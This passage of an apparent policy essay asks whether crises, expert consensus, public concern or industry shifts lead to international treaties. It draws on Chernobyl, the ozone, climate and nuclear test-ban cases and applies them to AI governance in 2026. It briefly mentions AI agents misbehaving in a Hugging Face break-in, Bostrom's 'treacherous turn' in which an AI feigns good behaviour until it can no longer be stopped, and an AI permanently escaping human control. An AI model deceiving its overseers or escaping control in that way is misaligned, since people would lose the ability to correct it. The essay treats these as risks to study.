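| Crisis | Harm | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
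| Chernobyl, 1986 | fallout across Europe; over 300,000 people moved | two binding conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | over $2 trillion in asset value lost | the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital standards for banks |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | over 200,000 computers infected in a day; about $8 billion lost | little, beyond clearer norms against attacking hospitals |
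| COVID-19, from 2019 | at least 7 million deaths | a pandemic agreement with important parts missing or non-binding |

The pandemic was the deadliest crisis in the table but produced one of the weakest results, so the amount of harm can't be what matters most. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered, institutions such as central banks and the G20 already existed, experts understood how the trouble spread, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. In the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

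The Hugging Face incident met few of these conditions. The harm was slight and fell mainly on one company. Governments had safety institutes but no international body that could order a company to do anything. Observers disagreed about whether the cause was a dangerous technology or carelessness. Trump had some authority to act quickly, as the June export controls had shown, but he did not want to slow American companies down.

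Even a much worse incident might not move governments. If an American model attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might see it as an act of war or American negligence rather than a danger common to both countries. The incident channel could help the two governments agree on what had happened. Without that, a large AI crisis could lead to the same kind of quarrel as COVID-19 did.

Even the successful cases fall short of what supporters of an AI treaty want. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to two conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping in emergencies. Neither limited the building of reactors. The new capital standards for banks had legal force only where governments wrote them into national law. A crisis can speed up cooperation, but none of these crises led countries to stop developing a technology.

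Wilkinson and colleagues selected crises and looked at what came next, so their work also can't show that a crisis is necessary. The Option Space mentions the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, which countries negotiated before any major disaster, though it says AI would probably be harder. If the new US Congress passed a binding limit without a disaster, and other countries followed, that would be evidence against the claim that a crisis is necessary. So far, the record of 2026 fits that claim and the view that no crisis would be enough to overcome the rivalry equally well.

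The closest precedent for the break-in may be the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which The Option Space also examines. A reactor there partly melted down but released very little radiation. No treaty followed, because the harm stayed within one country. But the American industry created a body to inspect its plants and compare their performance, and after Chernobyl operators around the world copied it. The White House accord could become a similar model, but only if its audits are as rigorous, and so far each company has promised only to arrange its own audits.

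### Why attention did not become a limit

By mid-September the timing of Amodei's plan seemed excellent. According to Alberto, Coxon had made safety a mainstream concern, the hacks had made it concrete, and two American companies were far enough ahead to slow down without losing to China. But the plan failed because Trump and the Chinese government both rejected it.

In Kingdon's terms, the year's events made many more politicians recognise a problem. Proposals were available, from the Frontier Act to Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, although nobody had yet solved the problem of verification. Political conditions were unfavourable because the president dismissed the danger, the House was in recess and two governments suspected each other. Governments therefore chose measures they could take despite these obstacles, such as dialogues, voluntary audits and national powers to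 inspect.

Democrats have since won both houses of Congress in the November election and take over in January. According to LaCasse, House Democrats were planning before the election to create a committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Some House Democrats already sit on committees that oversee AI and may not want to share that role. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes.

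### Has attention lasted into December?

The incidents and warnings have moved officials and company leaders. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. Security agencies evidently still see AI as urgent, although cryptography is a more familiar concern for them than the loss of human control.

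There is less evidence about the public. In September, at the height of the news coverage, the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem was still 1% or less. Pollsters would need to repeat that question over the winter to show whether concern has grown or faded.

In a 1972 article, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, then realises what solving it would cost, and loses interest. AI safety went through something like this in the 15 months between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Coxon resigned only three months ago, so it is too soon to tell whether the same thing is happening again. This time some of the follow-up has fixed dates, since Congress meets in January and Britain will host the G20 next year whether or not AI is in the news.

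### The danger of waiting for a disaster

A crisis can lead to a treaty only if people are still able to negotiate afterwards. Governments and institutions survived the other crises in the table, but they would not survive an AI system permanently escaping human control.

Suppose that of every 100 AI incidents, 70 are minor, 25 are serious but recoverable, and 5 are irreversible (the numbers are invented). If governments act after the first incident of any kind, there is a 5% chance that it is already too late. If they wait for one that is at least serious, the chance rises to about 17%, because 5 of those 30 incidents are irreversible. The real odds may also get worse over time. Coxon thinks current models can't cause extinction, but the next ones will be more capable, and the same misbehaviour could then do far more harm.

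There may be no serious warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to stop it if it misbehaves, then turns on them once they no longer can. The Hugging Face incident is mildly reassuring on this point, since the agents misbehaved long before they could have taken over anything. But it is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would also misbehave so early.

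Acting on small incidents has its own risks. The Three Mile Island accident did almost no direct harm, yet it helped turn Americans against nuclear power. Companies cancelled many planned reactors in the following years, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. A similar reaction to a minor AI incident could delay useful medicines for decades. People who oppose limits on AI can reasonably fear that politicians will write rules in a panic and never repeal them.

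Wilkinson and colleagues propose reducing both dangers by preparing before a crisis. Governments would draft treaties in advance, agree which events would trigger emergency powers, and give their safety institutes a formal role in the response. Choosing the triggers calmly could prevent both panic and delay. Governments would still need to find out when a trigger had been reached. In July the victim raised the alarm, not OpenAI, and the September accord doesn't require companies to tell the government about future attacks.

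## What do the ozone, climate and nuclear treaties show?

Governments have sometimes limited a dangerous technology without waiting for a disaster like Chernobyl. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Governments have done much less about climate change, although scientists broadly agree about its cause.

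These histories can test whether expert agreement, public awareness and political will are each necessary or sufficient for a treaty. One agreement reached without a factor is enough to show that the factor isn't necessary, and one failure despite it is enough to show that it isn't sufficient. But a handful of cases can't show how much each factor usually contributes.

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

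Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer.

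Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these chemicals, six months before firm evidence of ozone loss over populated regions came in March 1988. This history doesn't fit well with *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which lists "clear scientific consensus on risks" among the conditions for the treaty's success. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, quotes a verdict that in 1978 scientists agreed only that CFCs were a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger. The US National Academy of Sciences then cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2 and 4%. British scientists reported a seasonal "hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but most of their colleagues considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that when talks began, thirty years of measurements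 had shown no statistically meaningful loss outside the polar regions.

Benedick still calls international scientific consensus "essential". The two views are compatible because the scientists had agreed on the state of the evidence, including its gaps. About 150 scientists from several countries had worked on a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, so negotiators argued from the same data. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) gives such reports less credit and puts more weight on new products and commercial rivalry. In both accounts, governments acted before experts had settled the question, so they did not need full expert agreement.

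The political scientist Peter Haas explains the ozone treaty partly through an epistemic community, a network of experts who advise governments and share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. His *Introduction* (1992) argues that leaders who don't understand a technical problem turn to these experts, who can then change what the leaders think their country's interests are. In a companion article, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that the ozone community mattered most because it influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Their decisions changed the situation for every other government and company.

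AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community in this sense because, as Field found, they hold two quite different views of what advanced AI would be. People who work on AI safety come closer to being one. The ozone case suggests that a small group can be enough if the right government and company listen to it, though Haas stresses that the balance of power between countries limits what experts can achieve.

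### What the public did

Public concern about ozone had its greatest effect a decade before the treaty. American shoppers turned against spray cans in the mid-1970s, and in 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols.

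Most people elsewhere were unaware of the problem or indifferent to it, according to Benedick. An Indian diplomat told him it was a "rich man's problem". Even in the United States, a poll taken just after the signing ranked ozone fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it (Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*). Governments therefore agreed the treaty without worldwide public concern, though it helped that American consumers had once cared enough to change what they bought.

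The poll may understate the effect of the Antarctic discovery. *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) argues that the ozone threat had simple images and a sense of immediate risk, which climate change lacked. The idea of an ozone "hole" could alarm politicians and journalists even if most voters were more worried about their tap water.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it spent years arguing that the research did not yet show one. In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, it announced its support for international limits.

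Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found several motives. That summer two DuPont scientists modelled rising production and concluded that it would cause significant ozone loss. Managers also expected strict American rules whatever the company did. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market after the aerosol ban, because European companies carried on selling, so DuPont was better off with a rule that bound all producers than with one that bound only Americans.

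The treaty also offered DuPont a more profitable business. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s, after spending some $70 million on research. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. Yet the extra cost to the public was small. To use invented numbers, if the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $5 and the substitute cost seven times as much, the refrigerator would cost $30 more, or 6%. No manufacturer would choose to pay that alone, but few would suffer if all of them had to.

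In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, after evidence came out of ozone losses over populated areas. Three weeks earlier, its chairman had said that the science did not call for dramatic cuts (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). The company kept its old promise only after a treaty was in place and it had a replacement product.

Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for more such alliances of "the green and the greedy". In the AI debate, David Sacks has attacked a similar alliance as regulatory capture. The ozone case shows that a rule can enrich a leading company and still be worth having. But substitutes for CFCs caused other problems, including adding to global warming. Congress later restricted some that DuPont had wanted to sell for longer.

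European governments resisted until late in the talks, and Benedick's team found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Some of Ronald Reagan's officials tried to reverse the American position, claiming that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. After widespread ridicule, Reagan personally decided to support strong controls. He needed some political will to do this, but he would have needed more if DuPont had still opposed him.

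The Clean Air Act also helped. Since 1977 it had let regulators restrict any substance they could "reasonably" expect to harm the stratosphere, even without conclusive proof. This made the threat of domestic rules credible, which gave companies a reason to prefer a treaty.

Compliance with the ozone treaty was fairly easy to check. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and the industry already had a reliable system for reporting output. A country's consumption was its production plus imports, minus exports and any amount destroyed. Air samples provided a second check. In 2018 scientists used them to report that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

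The first treaty required only a 50% cut. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch.

### Climate: agreement without much action

Scientists have studied carbon dioxide and warming since the nineteenth century, and the great majority now agree that humans are heating the planet. A 2023 survey cited by Rose, in a London School of Economics dissertation, found that most people worldwide knew about climate change, worried about it and wanted governments to make it a high priority. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Expert agreement and public awareness, even together, are therefore not enough to ensure that emissions fall.

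Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, which set a goal but no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Before the final talks, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no emissions limits for developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Governments failed to agree on binding successor targets in Copenhagen in 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress.

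Costs explain much of the difference between the climate and ozone treaties. Energy, transport, farming and housing all depend on fossil fuels, so a limit on them would hurt far more people and companies. Maxwell and Briscoe note that these losses are concentrated while the benefits are spread across everyone, which gives the losers more reason to organise. Checking compliance is a smaller problem, because a large country can't easily hide how much coal, oil and gas it burns.

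Opponents have also run campaigns that make experts look more divided or less certain than they are. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace this method to tobacco companies, which couldn't disprove the link between smoking and cancer and instead paid for research and spokesmen to keep the question open. "Doubt is our product," one tobacco executive wrote in 1969. The book also follows a few physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, who disputed the evidence on acid rain, ozone and global warming. According to the book, they were Cold War veterans who saw environmental rules as a step towards socialism, so money was not their only motive.

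Such a campaign can help delay action without winning the scientific argument. If a journalist gives both sides equal space, a small minority looks like half the field, and a politician who wants to delay has a respectable excuse. Benedick gives the example of the Heidelberg Appeal, which opponents of climate action cited as proof that more than 4,000 scientists rejected the danger, although the document never mentions the climate.

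Organised efforts to spread doubt can't fully explain slow climate action, because companies tried the same tactic on ozone. Smith (1998) compares DuPont's early denials with those of oil companies in the 1990s. The tactic failed on ozone once DuPont, the largest producer, wanted a treaty. The experiments on consensus messages also suggest that doubt is only part of the explanation, since correcting people's beliefs about what scientists think hardly changed their support for action.

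The label does not fit everyone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe. AI researchers are divided, and many sceptics have no company to protect. A better sign of organised doubt is a campaign that repeats an objection long after researchers have answered it, or cites signatories in support of a claim they never made. Benedick also saw a risk in overstating the danger. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, and he thinks alarmism by some environmental groups after the hot summer of 1988 provoked a backlash on climate.

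### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear bombs in the open air, and the fallout spread around the world. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists. Other scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the health risk was tiny. Experts agreed that fallout was radioactive but disagreed about how many people it would harm.

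Parents worried about radioactive milk without needing a precise number. Researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and measured strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium in the body. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much of it as children born in 1950. That figure can't have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 hadn't yet shed their baby teeth when governments signed it, but results published in 1961 had already shown a rise.

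John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. They couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. If both leaders meant what they said, political will was not enough for a complete ban.

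They solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. Countries could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, so inspectors were no longer needed. The remaining talks took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Public pressure was one of several motives for the nuclear test ban. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators cared about world opinion, as well as allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The magazine editor Norman Cousins, who campaigned against testing, carried messages between them and helped write the Kennedy speech that Khrushchev welcomed, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in OpEdNews (2023).

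The two superpowers went on to explode more bombs underground than they had in the open. The public lost interest once the fallout was gone, as the historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. An AI agreement that dealt only with the most visible harms could have the same effect.

### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

Mass protest returned when Reagan began a nuclear build-up in 1981. The researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed a freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that polls in 1983 found 72% in favour and 20% against.

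In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan had seen it a month earlier and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to prevent nuclear war. The film didn't change his immediate plans, since American missiles began arriving in Western Europe that November. He had been saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" since April 1982, so that line didn't come from the film.

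A year later Reagan won 49 of 50 states against a Democrat who supported the freeze, and the superpowers never negotiated one. People knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and most voters supported a freeze, but that was not enough to bring one about either.

In December 1987, however, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters influenced the treaty.

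George H. W. Bush said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," and credited American strength. The historian John Lewis Gaddis takes a similar view. Supporters of this account argue that the missiles in Europe gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and that Reagan got rid of weapons the movement had only asked him to freeze.

Wittner argues the opposite in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, partly from interviews with Reagan's officials. The treaty's central idea was the "zero option", under which neither side would keep such missiles. Reagan proposed it in November 1981, during huge protests in Europe, and several officials connected it to public opinion there. One said the administration expected Moscow to refuse. Under pressure from voters, Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX long-range missiles Reagan wanted, and expected serious arms talks in return. In February 1987 Gorbachev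 stopped insisting that a missile treaty also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences. According to notes from a Soviet leadership meeting, he called this a response to public opinion around the world.

Those notes are better evidence than interviews given years later, but they don't show that opinion was his main reason. Brookings (2016) points out that Gorbachev also doubted the value of heavy military spending when the Soviet economy was in such trouble. A review of William Knoblauch's book, *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), describes a middle position, that activists didn't force Reagan to act but didn't fail either.

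The timing supports something like that middle position. Protest peaked in 1982 and 1983, but the treaty came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, so protest alone can't explain it. Protest does help explain why the zero option was available for Gorbachev to accept. By then Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". Some officials had intended the proposal as propaganda, but it had become hard to abandon. The same could happen to the AI pledges that governments now make easily.

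The INF Treaty also had much stronger checks than the test ban. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside a factory in each country.

### The cases side by side

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | on the evidence, not yet on proof | strong on the cause | on the danger of war, not on fallout's toll or the remedy |
| Public | concerned in the US, indifferent elsewhere | widely aware and worried | alarmed in waves |
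| Who stood to lose | a few companies, which had substitutes | much of the economy | armed forces and arms makers |
| Checking | easy | fairly easy | remote in 1963, on site in 1987 |
| What moved leaders | DuPont's shift, the ozone hole, threat of US rules | little so far | near-war, protest, Gorbachev |
| Result | binding phase-out | mostly voluntary targets | partial test ban; one class of missiles destroyed |

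Of the three cases, ozone is the most like AI. As with ozone, a few companies lead the AI field, scientists have predicted the worst harm before anyone has observed it, and industry leaders have asked for common rules. But DuPont could replace CFCs, which were barely profitable, with a better product. Specialised AI for science and medicine might replace some of what people want from superintelligence, but not the advantage over rivals that governments hope for. The main CFC producers were also all in allied countries, whereas the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. And because ozone loss builds up over decades, negotiators could start with a weak treaty and tighten it three years later. Tightening a weak AI treaty would be too late if people had already permanently lost control of AI.

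An AI treaty looks easier than a climate treaty in one way, because billions of people burn fossil fuels and only a few companies can train the most capable models. It looks harder in another way, because a single AI project outside the agreement could cause a catastrophe by itself. Emissions add up, so a climate agreement that covers 90% of them prevents most of the damage. Climate negotiators have also had more than thirty years, while an AI treaty that took even five could end up regulating systems that nobody used any more.

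Nuclear weapons are the usual model for AI treaties because they involve rival powers and a danger to everyone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) contrasts them with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system and which some members have violated. An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, because inspectors can count missiles, but anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy them in secret. Missiles also have no commercial use, and people had seen what a nuclear bomb did to Hiroshima. Most importantly, the INF Treaty covered a small part of each side's arsenal and left both with thousands of warheads to deter the other. A ban on superintelligence would require each government to give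 up the one system it thinks might decide its rivalry with the others.
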